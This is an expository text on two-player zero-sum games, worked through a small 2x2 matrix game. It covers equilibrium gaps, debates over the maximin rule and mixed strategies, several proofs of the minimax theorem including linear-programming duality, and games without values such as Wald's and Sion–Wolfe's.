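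If both players of M choose by tossing fair coins, the expected payoff is 1/4. Player 1 could get 1/2 by playing Row 1 instead, a gain of 1/4. Player 2 could reduce her expected payment to 0 by playing Column 2 instead, also a gain of 1/4. The gap is the sum of these two gains, 1/2.

The gap also measures how far the two strategies fall short of the best guarantees. Player 1's fair coin guarantees him 0, which is 1/5 below the value. Player 2's fair coin limits her payment to 1/2, which is 3/10 above the value. These shortfalls add up to 1/2, which is the gap. Someone who doesn't yet know the value can still tell that it lies between the two guarantees, here 0 and 1/2, and the gap is the length of that interval. Writers on optimization call the same quantity the duality gap. The related term exploitability usually means half the gap or the shortfall of one player's strategy.

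A pair is an ε-equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. Two fair coins form a 1/4-equilibrium of M. In a zero-sum game, the best row against y gives Player 1 at least v, and his payoff is within ε of that, so he gets at least v − ε. By the same reasoning for Player 2, the payoff is at most v + ε. Player 2 can lower the payoff by at most ε by deviating, so Player 1's strategy guarantees him at least v − 2ε.

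A payoff near v does not imply a small gap. If Player 1 plays p = 2/5 and Player 2 always plays Column 1, the payoff is 1/5, but Player 1 could raise it to 2 by always playing Row 1, so the gap is 9/5. A small gap also does not mean that the strategies are close to an equilibrium. If we divide every entry of M by 100, the gap for two fair coins shrinks to 1/200, but their probabilities of 1/2 are still as far from 2/5 as before.

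### The argument from the guarantee

None of this yet shows that Player 1 should play p = 2/5. The simplest argument for playing it is that it guarantees him 1/5, no other strategy guarantees as much, and a player who can't predict his opponent should choose the best guarantee. The first two claims are mathematical, but the third is a principle about how to act under uncertainty, and it has long been disputed. In *Justifying optimal play via consistency*, Brandl and Brandt (2019) call the common view that rational players must play maximin strategies "premature". They quote Bacharach's judgment that von Neumann and Morgenstern's own arguments for it were "suggestive rather than apodictic".

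Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, examined game theory with probabilities treated as degrees of belief. A player can then assign a probability to what his opponent will do, and he should choose the strategy with the highest expected payoff given that probability. In M, the equilibrium mixture is a best choice for Player 1 only if he thinks that q is exactly 2/5, and then every other strategy is equally good. On this view, a player needs a good forecast of his opponent's play and does not need a solution concept.

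John Harsanyi, who shared the 1994 economics Nobel with Nash, replied in the same issue of the journal. In *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, he objected that such a player ignores important information, which is that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He added that the theory can help players form sensible expectations even when they don't expect complete rationality.

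In M, however, this information doesn't narrow the forecast at all. Player 2 might play Column 1 because she expects Player 1 to play Row 2. She might expect Row 2 because she thinks he expects Column 2, and she can justify that by supposing he thinks she expects Row 1. He would play Row 1 if he expected Column 1, which brings the chain back to its start. Each player responds sensibly to their beliefs, and similar reasoning can justify every other choice. Harsanyi's reply therefore needs a further premise about how the players' beliefs are related.

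Another defense derives the cautious rule from axioms about consistent choice. In *A Neo2 Bayesian Foundation of the Maxmin Value for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games*, Hart, Modica and Schmeidler (1994) observe that the usual axioms for expected utility don't imply that a player should rate a game by its value, and they add an axiom that does. It requires that Player 1 never rate a game lower after two columns are each replaced with their average, and never rate it higher after the same change to two rows. Averaging the columns of M makes both of them (1/2, 0), and the value rises from 1/5 to 1/2 because Player 2's choice no longer affects the payoff. Averaging the rows instead makes Player 1's choice irrelevant, and the value falls to 0.

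A player who is certain that Player 2 will choose Column 1 breaks this axiom, since he expects to win 2 in M but only 1/2 after the columns are averaged. It is hard to call him irrational for that reason alone. Hart and colleagues also concede that rating games by their value doesn't automatically justify playing maximin strategies.

Brandl and Brandt show that a player must play a maximin strategy if he meets three requirements and believes that his opponent does too. First, duplicate actions should make no difference, except to how a player divides probability among his own duplicates. Second, if the same pair of strategies is right for two games, it should also be right when a coin toss decides which of the two is played. Third, no player should choose a dominated action with certainty.

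The requirement about duplicates is more compelling than it seems. Suppose Player 1 always expects his opponent to choose each column equally often, so he plays Row 1 in M. If Player 2 is given a second copy of Column 2, Player 1 expects Column 1 only a third of the time and switches to Row 2, although nothing of substance has changed. This is a fair criticism of a mechanical forecast, but it has less force against a player who has seen real opponents get distracted by duplicates.

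### The argument from a theory that both players know

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern asked readers to imagine a complete and convincing theory of how to play zero-sum games. Both players know the theory, and each knows that the other would be foolish to ignore it. Player 1 must then assume that Player 2 knows the probabilities he assigns to his moves, but not which move he will draw. Player 2 can use this knowledge to hold him to the lowest expected payoff his strategy allows, so Player 1 should choose the strategy for which that payoff is highest. In M, that strategy is p = 2/5.

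Nash reasoned similarly on page 23 of his thesis, where he asked what a "rational" prediction of the players' behavior would be (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994, *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*). If both players can work out the prediction and neither then wants to depart from it, the prediction must be an equilibrium.

This reasoning shows what a theory must recommend if everyone is to know it and still follow it. It doesn't show that such a theory exists, or that a particular opponent knows it. The step in which Player 2 finds out Player 1's strategy also has a problem. If she follows the theory, she plays q = 2/5, and Player 1 gets 1/5 whatever he does. She can exploit him only by abandoning the theory, but she was thought to know his strategy because both of them would follow it.

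In 1956 Daniel Ellsberg attacked the idea that a player should choose as if his opponent moved second and saw his choice. Bacharach agreed, in a passage that Brandl and Brandt quote, that "convincing reasons for A to assume that it obtains are missing". In a simultaneous-move game, the opponent chooses without seeing the player's choice.

A forum post, *Why you should minimax in two player zero sum games*, repairs the argument by stating what Player 1 has to believe, which is that Player 2 correctly estimates the payoff of her own strategy, whatever he plays, and won't stay with it when she thinks another is better. She knows that q = 2/5 would limit her average payment to 1/5, so she never knowingly pays more. Player 1 therefore can't expect more than 1/5 from any strategy, and p = 2/5 gives him at least that. This assumption is weaker than the original one because she doesn't have to find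 her best reply. The conclusion is also weaker, because another strategy might do just as well if he is sure that it will also bring him 1/5.

The argument still depends mostly on the words "whatever strategy he uses". That assumption is reasonable if Player 2 has watched Player 1 play a thousand rounds or can simulate him, but much less so if two strangers play once with sealed envelopes. As the post notes, the argument also doesn't extend to games with more players or overlapping interests, because one player in those games isn't generally trying to minimize another's payoff.

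### What the players would have to know

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) ask what players must know for an equilibrium to follow. They first observe that if each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows the other's strategy, then each strategy is a best response to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium. For mixed strategies, the players have to know each other's probabilities but not the results of the draws.

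In Aumann and Brandenburger's main result for two players, neither player has to randomize. Each picks a definite action, and the probabilities in a mixed strategy describe the other player's belief about that action, called a conjecture. A player is rational if the chosen action maximizes expected payoff given that player's conjecture, and "knowing" something means giving it probability 1. If both players know the payoffs, know that the other is rational and know the other's conjecture, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

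To prove this for M, let q be the probability that Player 1 gives to Column 1, and p the probability that Player 2 gives to Row 1. Suppose p is strictly between 0 and 1, so that Player 2 thinks either row possible. Player 2 knows that Player 1 is rational and has conjecture q, so both rows must be best responses to q. That happens only at q = 2/5. Player 1 therefore thinks both columns possible, and the same reasoning gives p = 2/5. If p were 1, Row 1 would have to be a best response to q, so q would be at least 2/5 and Player 1 would think Column 1 possible. But a rational Player 2 who is sure of Row 1 never plays Column 1, and Player 1 knows this, so p cannot be 1. The case p = 0 fails in the same way.

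Aumann and Brandenburger showed that, for two players to be in equilibrium, it is enough that each knows the relevant facts, even if neither knows that the other knows them. Equilibrium had commonly been said to require common knowledge, in which everyone knows the facts, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. With three or more players, the players' conjectures do have to be common knowledge, and their beliefs have to come from a common prior, which means that they would agree if they had the same information. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by chance without knowing anything.

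The obvious objection is that people rarely know what others think. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows what a salesman expects of her because she knows which statistics he has about how customers bargain. They present this as a possible case and say they don't want to make too much of it. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, a survey of such results, ends by expressing dissatisfaction with them as a justification of Nash equilibrium, partly because of the common prior. The complaint about the common prior doesn't apply to two-player games, but the assumption that players know each other's conjectures remains.

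Aumann and Brandenburger say that their approach describes what players do and believe, and doesn't prescribe anything. If both players of M hold the equilibrium conjectures, either row is rational for Player 1 and either column for Player 2, so all four cells are possible. Osborne and Rubinstein raise this point against any interpretation of mixed strategies as beliefs, which they say leaves the equilibrium with little predictive power.

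According to Brandl and Brandt, Aumann and Drèze showed in 2008 that players of a zero-sum game should expect the value of the game as their payoff if their rationality is common knowledge and their beliefs have a common prior. The players of M might then know what the game is worth to them without having a particular reason to play p = 2/5.

### When one player has already moved

Even critics of the minimax rule have tended to accept it for games with a single simultaneous choice. Aumann and Maschler (1972), in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, reported general agreement that it is "intuitively satisfactory" for matrix games. They doubted that the same holds for games where players move in turn, even though such a game can be written as a matrix by listing one player's complete plans as rows and the other's as columns.

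Ponssard (1974) restates their point with a small poker game in *Behavioral Strategies in Zero Sum Games in Extensive Form*. Player 1 draws a high or a low card with equal probability and looks at it. He can drop out for a payoff of 0, or make a small or a large raise. Player 2 can then drop out and pay 1, or call. If she calls a large raise, she pays 3 against a high card and wins 2 against a low one. If she calls a small raise, she pays 2 against a high card and wins 1 against a low one.

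In equilibrium, Player 1 always makes the large raise with a high card and bluffs with a large raise two-thirds of the time with a low card. Player 2 calls a large raise with probability 1/3. The value of the game is 5/6, and Player 2's strategy guarantees that her expected loss before any cards are drawn is no more than 5/6.

Suppose that Player 1 has made the large raise. If he raises only with high cards, her plan of calling a third of the time loses (2/3)(1) + (1/3)(3) = 5/3 on average, while dropping out loses exactly 1. A player who wants the best guarantee from here on should therefore always drop out. But if she planned to do that from the start, he could raise with every card and win 1 each time, which is more than 5/6. So if she seeks the best guarantee when she makes her plan, she should call a third of the time, but if she seeks it after the raise, she should never call.

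Her plan is still a best response to his equilibrium strategy. Given that strategy, a large raise means a high card with probability 3/5, so calling loses her (3/5)(3) − (2/5)(2) = 1 on average, the same as dropping out. But she has a weaker reason to follow the plan than she had before the raise, because she now has to trust him to bluff as often as the equilibrium prescribes, much as a player in a game that isn't zero-sum generally has to trust the other player to follow the equilibrium.

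Player 1 never makes the small raise in equilibrium, so if Player 2 sees it, she knows only that he has made a mistake. Her equilibrium strategy is to drop out with a probability between 1/3 and 1/2. That would be a best response if the card were high with probability 2/3, but, as Ponssard observes, the theory doesn't specify how people make mistakes. The threat of this reply deters Player 1 from making the small raise, but once he has made it, she has no reason to carry out the threat in a game they play only once.

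### Why an indifferent player should mix

If Player 1 is sure that Player 2 will play q = 2/5 in M, then every p earns him 1/5, so his own payoffs give him no reason to choose Row 1 with probability exactly 2/5. If he isn't sure, he has a reason to choose p = 2/5, because it guarantees him at least 1/5 whatever Player 2 does.

Osborne and Rubinstein are skeptical that people deliberately randomize as the equilibrium suggests. A child playing a matching game with her fingers is usually guessing what the other child will do, or trying to mislead him. Tax authorities do audit at random, but they want taxpayers to know it and care how often they audit, because they are using chance to influence taxpayers' behavior. A player in a mixed equilibrium, by contrast, is indifferent between the actions she randomizes over.

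Harsanyi proposed another answer in 1973, which economists call purification. Real payoffs vary a little with a player's mood or circumstances, and the opponent can't see these variations. Suppose Player 1 gets a private bonus for playing Row 1. The bonus is equally likely to be anything between −0.1 and 0.1. Player 2 gets an independent bonus of the same kind for playing Column 1. Each player knows their own bonus but only the range of the other's.

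In the equilibrium of this disturbed game, Player 1 plays Row 1 whenever his bonus is above about 0.019, and Row 2 otherwise. He never randomizes, and he is almost never indifferent, but Player 2 sees only that he plays Row 1 with probability 0.404. Similarly, she plays Column 1 with probability 0.396. If the bonuses are ten times smaller, the probabilities are 0.4004 and 0.3996, and they approach 2/5 as the bonuses shrink to zero. Harsanyi proved that in almost all finite games, every mixed equilibrium is the limit of pure equilibria of this kind.

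Osborne and Rubinstein discuss a related interpretation, in which players respond to private information that has no effect on their payoffs. They find it hard to believe that a manager's deliberate choices depend on what he ate for breakfast. Harsanyi's version avoids this objection because the bonus gives the player a tiny but real reason to choose one row over the other. It is still open to another of their complaints, that people who use mixed equilibria seldom say what the hidden factors are.

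Purification also requires the players' beliefs to be very accurate. If Player 1 thinks that q is 0.45, Row 1 looks better to him by 0.25, which is more than any possible bonus, so he always plays it. Harsanyi therefore explains why players with accurate beliefs might behave as if they were mixing, but not how they form those beliefs.

*Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Bhaskar and Stinchcombe, 2024) applies random payoffs of this sort to games with several moves, where they are relevant to puzzles like the small raise. If the disturbances are large enough, Player 1 sometimes has a reason to make the small raise, and Player 2 can work out what it suggests about Player 1's card.

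Nash's own answer doesn't require any individual to mix. Near the end of his thesis he gives a "mass action" interpretation of equilibrium, which, as Kuhn notes in the 1994 seminar, he never published anywhere else. It replaces the two players with two large populations whose members meet in random pairs. In M, two-fifths of the row players could always play Row 1 while the rest always play Row 2, with the column players divided in the same way. Everyone earns what they would earn with any other action, and the probabilities are the shares of each population that play each action.

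Osborne and Rubinstein reply that this interpretation must specify what keeps the populations at those proportions. In biology, one test is whether mutants with a different strategy would die out. The even mixture in rock-paper-scissors fails this test because mutants who always play rock do exactly as well as everyone else, both against the majority and against each other.

In M, the incentive to return to equilibrium comes from the other population's response. If half the row players start playing Row 1, they still earn 1/5 and have no reason to change back. But the column players now do better with Column 2, and as more of them switch, Row 2 becomes the better row. Whether the two populations then settle at 2/5 or keep cycling around it depends on how they adjust, which the definition of equilibrium does not specify.

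## Why every finite matrix game has an equilibrium

M is small enough to solve by hand, and its equilibrium turned out to exist. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the same holds for every matrix A with finitely many rows and columns:

max over x of (min over y of x′Ay) = min over y of (max over x of x′Ay)

The left side never exceeds the right, and when the two are equal, any pair of strategies that attains the players' best guarantees forms an equilibrium. The remaining step is to prove that the two sides are always equal when players can use mixed strategies.

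### From Borel to Loomis

The French mathematician Émile Borel wrote about such games in the early 1920s. According to Raghavan, he suspected that some of them have no value even in mixed strategies. At a Göttingen seminar in December 1926, von Neumann presented his proof that they all have one. He submitted it to a journal the following July. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, accepts von Neumann's statement that he learned of Borel's notes only while correcting the printer's proofs of his paper. Borel presented von Neumann's short announcement to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in May 1928.

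In 1953 Maurice Fréchet argued that Borel was the true founder of game theory, partly because the minimax theorem follows easily from theorems about linear inequalities that were already known in 1928. Kjeldsen points out that von Neumann's first proof contains no system of linear inequalities and doesn't mention fixed points. The derivation was easy only for someone who already knew the theorem was connected to linear inequalities, and von Neumann recognized that connection, and the one to fixed points, gradually between 1928 and 1944.

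The 1928 proof is hard to follow, and later authors found much simpler ones. Jean Ville published the first elementary proof in 1938. He showed that in any matrix game, either Player 1 has a mixture that earns a positive amount against every column, or Player 2 has a mixture that holds every row to zero or less. The minimax theorem follows if we subtract the maximin from every entry of the matrix. Player 1 can't guarantee a positive amount in the new game, so Player 2 has a mixture that holds him to zero or less. In the original game, the same mixture holds him to at most the maximin.

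Lynn Loomis's 1946 proof takes half a page, and von Stengel thinks it should be the standard one in textbooks. It works by induction on the size of the matrix, starting from a single entry. Let u be the maximin and w the minimax, and let x and y be strategies that attain them. If every row has expected payoff w against y and every column has expected payoff u against x, then u and w both equal x′Ay, which completes the proof. Otherwise, some row has expected payoff less than w against y, or some column has expected payoff greater than u against x. The two cases are symmetric, so suppose it is a row, and delete it.

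By the induction hypothesis, the smaller game has a value z. Player 1 can't guarantee more with fewer rows, so z ≤ u. Suppose that z < w. Player 2 could then mix y with a small weight on her best strategy for the smaller game. Every remaining row would yield less than w against this mixture. The deleted row already yielded less than w against y, and it would still do so if the weight were small enough. Player 2 would then hold the payoff below w, which is impossible because w is the minimax. So w ≤ z ≤ u, and since u never exceeds w, all three are equal.

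### Nash's proof by a fixed point

Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has an equilibrium, whatever the number of players and whatever their payoffs. His proof uses a rule that adjusts everyone's strategy at once. For each of Player 1's rows, let gᵢ be the amount by which row i beats his current expected payoff, or zero if it doesn't beat it. The rule replaces each probability xᵢ by

(xᵢ + gᵢ) / (1 + g₁ + … + gₘ)

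Rows that beat the current payoff gain weight, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. Player 2 adjusts her columns in the same way, based on how much each column would lower Player 1's payoff.

When both players of M toss fair coins to choose their moves, each could gain 1/4 by deviating alone, Player 1 by playing Row 1 and Player 2 by playing Column 2. So g₁ is 1/4, and g₂ is 0 because Player 1 would earn less from Row 2 than from tossing the coin. The new probability of Row 1 is (1/2 + 1/4)/(1 + 1/4) = 3/5, and that of Row 2 is 2/5. The same calculation for Player 2 gives 2/5 for Column 1 and 3/5 for Column 2.

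The rest of the proof has three steps.

1. The rule is continuous, so a small change in the strategies produces only a small change in the result. Expected payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities, cutting off negative numbers at zero causes no jump, and the divisor is never less than 1.
2. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous rule that sends a closed, bounded, convex region into itself leaves at least one point where it is. On a line segment this is easy to see: the graph of such a rule starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it has to meet the diagonal somewhere. The strategy pairs of M form a square, with p along one side and q along the other, and the theorem applies there too.
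3. A pair that the rule leaves alone must be an equilibrium. Player 1's payoff is an average over the rows he uses, so at least one of these rows earns no more than that average. Its g is zero, and the rule divides its probability by 1 + g₁ + … + gₘ. If the probability doesn't change, the divisor must be 1, so every g is zero and no row beats his current payoff. The same reasoning applies to Player 2.

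Brouwer's theorem requires a continuous map, so the proof can't simply replace each strategy by a best response. In M, for example, Player 1's best response jumps from Row 2 to Row 1 as q passes 2/5. Nash's earlier proof, from 1950, handled such jumps with Kakutani's more general theorem, and he called the later version "a considerable improvement". Raghavan singles out the proofs by Kakutani and Nash as the ones that extend to more general situations, including games with states.

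The rule treats all players and actions alike, so it also preserves any symmetry in the game. Nash used this to show that every finite game has an equilibrium with the same symmetries as the game. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, must have an equilibrium in which both players use the same mixture.

The rule is not a good way to find an equilibrium, however. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but not that repeating the rule leads to it. After one step in M, q is at its equilibrium value of 2/5, but p is 3/5. Player 2 can then gain 2/5 by switching to Column 2, so the second step moves q away to 2/7. The equilibrium gap falls from 1/2 for the two coins to 2/5 after the first step, then rises to 22/35 (about 0.63) after the second. By the fifth step, p has dropped past 2/5 to about 0.25.

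### A proof that computes the strategies

In a linear program, one looks for the largest or smallest value of a linear expression whose variables have to satisfy linear inequalities. Player 1's search for his best guarantee has this form if we add a variable u for the guarantee itself:

maximize u, subject to (x′A)ⱼ ≥ u for every column j, with x₁ + … + xₘ = 1 and every xᵢ ≥ 0

Player 2 looks for the lowest ceiling w:

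minimize w, subject to (Ay)ᵢ ≤ w for every row i, with y₁ + … + yₙ = 1 and every yⱼ ≥ 0

For M, with p and q as before, the two programs are:

| Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|
| maximize u | minimize w |
| 3p − 1 ≥ u | 3q − 1 ≤ w |
| 1 − 2p ≥ u | 1 − 2q ≤ w |
| 0 ≤ p ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ q ≤ 1 |

We can solve Player 1's program by eliminating p. His first inequality requires p to be at least (1 + u)/3, and his second requires it to be at most (1 − u)/2. Some p satisfies both only if

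(1 + u)/3 ≤ (1 − u)/2, which means u ≤ 1/5

Requiring p to be between 0 and 1 adds only the weaker conditions u ≤ 1 and u ≤ 2. The best guarantee is therefore u = 1/5, where both bounds on p are 2/5. The same steps applied to Player 2's program give w = 1/5 and q = 2/5.

In fact, there is no need to solve the second program, because the first solution already contains Player 2's strategy. Eliminating p amounts to adding twice the first inequality to three times the second:

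2(3p − 1) + 3(1 − 2p) = 1 ≥ 5u

Dividing by 5 turns the multipliers into 2/5 for Column 1 and 3/5 for Column 2, which is her equilibrium mixture.

This method of removing variables one at a time is called Fourier–Motzkin elimination. Voorneveld (2024), in *Von Neumann's minimax theorem through Fourier-Motzkin elimination*, proves the minimax theorem using only this method. The argument works for a matrix of any size. Each elimination step produces new inequalities by adding non-negative multiples of old ones. When all the xᵢ are gone, the tightest remaining upper bound on u is the maximin. The multipliers on the column inequalities used to derive that bound, scaled to add up to 1, form a mixture for Player 2 against which no row earns more than the maximin. Player 2 can therefore hold Player 1 to that amount, so the minimax equals the maximin.

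The two programs are duals of each other. Every solution that satisfies the constraints of one gives a bound on the other, just as each player's guarantee limits what the opponent can guarantee. By the strong duality theorem of linear programming, the best values of two dual programs are equal whenever both have solutions that satisfy their constraints. Both programs here always have such solutions, because any mixture satisfies the constraints if u is low enough or w is high enough. Their best values are therefore equal, which proves the minimax theorem.

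In practice, one often adds a constant to make all the entries positive, which leads to a simpler program. Adding 2 to M gives rows (4, 1) and (1, 3). Player 2's program becomes:

maximize a + b, subject to 4a + b ≤ 1 and a + 3b ≤ 1, with a and b non-negative

The solution is a = 2/11 and b = 3/11, which sum to 5/11. The value of the shifted game is the reciprocal of that sum, 11/5, and subtracting 2 gives the value of the original game, 1/5. Multiplying a and b by 11/5 gives her probabilities, 2/5 and 3/5.

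### What each proof delivers

Nash's proof covers far more games than the linear programs, which require two players with opposed payoffs because Player 1's guarantee consists of one linear inequality per column only in that case. With three players, a player's expected payoff contains products of the other two players' probabilities, so the equilibrium conditions are no longer linear.

A matrix game with rational entries has a rational value and at least one rational equilibrium, because elimination uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, which never lead from rational numbers to irrational ones. Brooks and Reny (2023) note in *A canonical game* that the minimax theorem holds in any ordered field, including the rational numbers. A zero-sum game with three players may have only an irrational equilibrium. Nash's 1951 article includes a small three-player poker game in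 which the stakes are whole numbers of chips and the payoffs add up to zero. In its only equilibrium, the first player opens on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, or about 0.308.

Linear programming also provides an efficient way to compute equilibria of two-player zero-sum games. Adler (2010) recalls in *The Equivalence of Linear Programs and Zero-Sum Games* that algorithms can solve linear programs with rational data in polynomial time. The number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of bits needed to write the problem down. Fourier–Motzkin elimination does not run in polynomial time, because the number of inequalities can grow extremely fast as variables are eliminated. It is convenient for proofs and for two-by-two games, but other methods are better for large matrices.

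The programs also describe all the equilibria. A player's optimal strategies are the solutions of finitely many linear inequalities, so they form a convex set with flat sides and finitely many corners, and every optimal strategy is a mixture of those corners. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, gives a simple way to build games with many equilibria, which is to add a column whose entries all equal the same number, somewhat below the value. If we add a column of 1/10s to M, Player 2 will always choose it in equilibrium, and the value drops to 1/10. Any p from 11/30 to 9/20 is then optimal for Player 1, because it makes the other two columns yield at least 1/10. However, a matrix with entries drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost always has a single equilibrium.

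### From linear programs back to games

In October 1947 George Dantzig described his early ideas about linear programming to von Neumann, who responded with a lecture on duality. Von Neumann conjectured that duality and his minimax theorem were equivalent. The short argument above proves one direction. The other requires turning an arbitrary linear program into a game, and the published argument for this had a gap that lasted about sixty years.

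Dantzig's 1951 construction combines a linear program and its dual into one symmetric game. Each player has one action for each variable in the two programs, plus one extra action. Let t be the probability of the extra action in an optimal strategy. If t is positive, dividing the other probabilities by t gives optimal solutions to both programs. If t is zero, the strategy sometimes proves that at least one of the programs has no solution, but Dantzig pointed out that it doesn't always do so.

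An example from von Stengel makes the problem easy to see. Suppose we want to maximize b subject to b ≤ 1, where a and b are non-negative numbers and a plays no part. The answer is obviously b = 1. Writing d for the dual variable, Dantzig's game is:

| | a | b | d | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| t | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The last three actions form a game of rock-paper-scissors, and a ties with everything. If a player finds the strategy that plays b, d and t with probability 1/3 each, dividing by the probability of t gives the correct values, b = 1 and d = 1. But always playing a is also optimal, because it never loses. In that strategy the probability of t is zero, and the strategy contains no information about b.

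Textbooks closed the gap with Farkas's lemma, published by Gyula Farkas in 1902, which shows that an informative strategy always exists when it is needed. But the lemma also proves strong duality directly, without any games, so Adler calls the resulting argument a tautology "in a sense". His 2013 journal paper contains two proper reductions. The first adds a limit on the sum of the variables, large enough not to rule out a solution, which forces t to be positive. The second solves a series of games and uses each uninformative answer to remove variables from the problem, so the series must end.

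Adler's proof that his single game works relies on strong duality, which Brooks and Reny saw as a gap. They constructed a game in which one player tries to present optimal solutions and the other tries to prove that there are none. Every equilibrium of this game contains either the solutions or the proof. Since the minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium, strong duality follows directly, which makes their result a true counterpart to von Neumann's argument.

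von Stengel achieves much the same by adding a single row to Dantzig's game. In the example, the new row pays Player 1 one unit against a, b or d and costs him three units against t. Player 2 can no longer hide in a, since she would lose a unit every time. To avoid losing on average, she has to play t at least a quarter of the time, and then her strategy reveals the solution. For larger programs the penalty of three units may have to be an enormous number, but the number of digits needed to write it grows only polynomially.

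Researchers have since extended the link to semidefinite programs, in which the unknown is a matrix and the constraints restrict its eigenvalues. *On the equivalence of semidefinite programming and zero-sum semidefinite games* (2026) establishes a similar equivalence under an extra condition, which is needed because duality results are weaker for these programs than for linear ones.

### Infinitely many actions

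The minimax theorem assumes that the players can mix and that each has finitely many actions. Without mixing, M has no equilibrium. A game with infinitely many actions can still have an equilibrium. If the players of Plus One could write down any positive whole number, the mixture of 1, 2 and 3 would still be an equilibrium strategy, because every number above 3 loses to it on average.

Abraham Wald gave a simple game in 1945 that has no equilibrium. Each player picks a positive whole number, and whoever picks the higher number wins one unit from the other. A tie pays nothing. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, since a player who isn't winning can always go higher. Mixed strategies don't help, because however Player 1 spreads his probability, there is some number N that he reaches or exceeds less than 1% of the time. If Player 2 picks N, she wins more than 99% of the time. She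 can bring her chance of winning as close to 100% as she likes by choosing a large enough N, so no strategy guarantees Player 1 an expected payoff above −1. By the same argument, no strategy of Player 2 limits her expected loss to less than 1.

The gap between the two guarantees is therefore 2, the largest it could be in this game. For any pair of strategies, the two players' possible gains from deviating alone add up to 2, so at least one player could gain 1 or come arbitrarily close. The game therefore has no approximate equilibrium with ε less than 1. But if the numbers have an upper limit, however high, both players pick the highest number and the value is 0.

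*Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* (Aspect and Ewerhart, 2026) cites a 2025 theorem by Ron Holzman about games in which every outcome is a win for one player or the other. Holzman proved that such a game and all the smaller games inside it have the minimax property exactly when none of them has the structure of a "larger number game" like Wald's. The paper also uses a 1958 result by J. E. L. Peck, which implies that the games studied there have a value whenever one player is limited to finitely many actions.

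In Wald's game the numbers have no upper limit, but a limit isn't enough to guarantee a value. Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe showed this in 1957 with a game in which Player 1 chooses a number x from 0 to 1 and Player 2 chooses a number y from the same range. The payoff to Player 1 is:

- 1 if y is less than x or greater than x + 1/2
- −1 if y is between x and x + 1/2
- 0 if y equals x or x + 1/2

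So Player 2 wants to be above Player 1, but by less than 1/2. Player 1 can guarantee average winnings of at least 1/3 by choosing 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. If Player 2's number y is strictly between 0 and 1/2, Player 1 loses one unit when he chose 0 and wins one when he chose 1, which averages 1/3. If y is 1, he wins one unit when he chose 0 and ties when he chose 1, which also averages 1/3. Any other y is better for Player 1. Player 2 can hold Player 1's average winnings to at most 3/7 by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

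Sion and Wolfe proved that the best guarantees for the two players are 1/3 and 3/7. No mixed strategies can close this gap of 2/21, so no ε-equilibrium exists for ε below 1/21. Aspect and Ewerhart explain that the result depends on who can choose the number closest to 1/2 while staying below it. There is no closest number, so whoever commits to a mixture first leaves room for the other to choose numbers closer to 1/2.

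Dividing the range into equal steps and letting the steps shrink does not settle the matter, because different grids give different values. Aspect and Ewerhart found that with an even number of steps (at least four), the value is always 2/5, which lies between the two guarantees. With an odd number of steps, no two grid points are exactly 1/2 apart, so the case y = x + 1/2 never arises, and the value under the original payoffs is 3/7. Moving that boundary slightly restores the case, and the value is then 1/3 if the shift favors Player 2 and 1/2 if it favors Player 1. The value 1/2 is outside the range of the two guarantees, even though the shift becomes negligible as the grid gets finer.

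Glicksberg (1952) proved a minimax theorem that excludes both kinds of failure. It applies if each player's set of actions is compact and the payoff is continuous. A set of numbers is compact if it is bounded and contains its endpoints and limits. The range from 0 to 1, including both endpoints, is compact, but the set of all positive whole numbers isn't, so the theorem doesn't apply to Wald's game. These conditions aren't necessary for an equilibrium, since the unlimited version of Plus One has one without meeting them.

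RAND's *Minimax Theorem for Upper and Lower Semicontinuous Payoffs* covers payoffs with jumps, provided they are upper semicontinuous everywhere or lower semicontinuous everywhere. At a jump, an upper semicontinuous payoff is at least as high as the values it approaches from nearby, and a lower semicontinuous payoff is at least as low. Sion and Wolfe's payoff is neither, because it is 0 on the lines where it jumps between −1 and 1.

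Changing the payoff on those two lines restores the value, but the value depends on the new payoff. If Player 1 receives 1 on both lines, he always wins by choosing 1, so the value is 1. If he receives −1 on both, the value is 0. He can guarantee an expected payoff of 0 by choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Player 2 can prevent him from expecting more by choosing 1/2 or 1 with equal probability.

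## Games with states and the sum of discounted rewards

### Playing M again and again

Now suppose the players play M repeatedly, and each sees the other's choice after every stage. Suppose also that later payments count for less, so one unit received t stages from now is worth (3/4)ᵗ units today. The number 3/4 is the discount factor, γ. The weights 1, 3/4, 9/16 and so on add up to 4, because their sum W satisfies W = 1 + (3/4)W.

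Player 1 can play Row 1 with probability 2/5 at every stage, drawing independently each time. His expected payoff is then 1/5 per stage whatever Player 2 does, so his expected discounted total is 4 × 1/5 = 4/5. Player 2 can limit him to the same expected total by playing Column 1 with probability 2/5 at every stage. The repeated game therefore has value 4/5. By the same argument, any matrix game with value v has value v/(1 − γ) when the players repeat it forever.

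Neither player needs the history of play to secure this total, and neither can use it to do better. If Player 1 draws each row independently, even a complete record of his past rows does not help Player 2 predict the next one. History is more useful in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate for as long as the other does. In M the players have no common gain that a threat to stop cooperating could protect.

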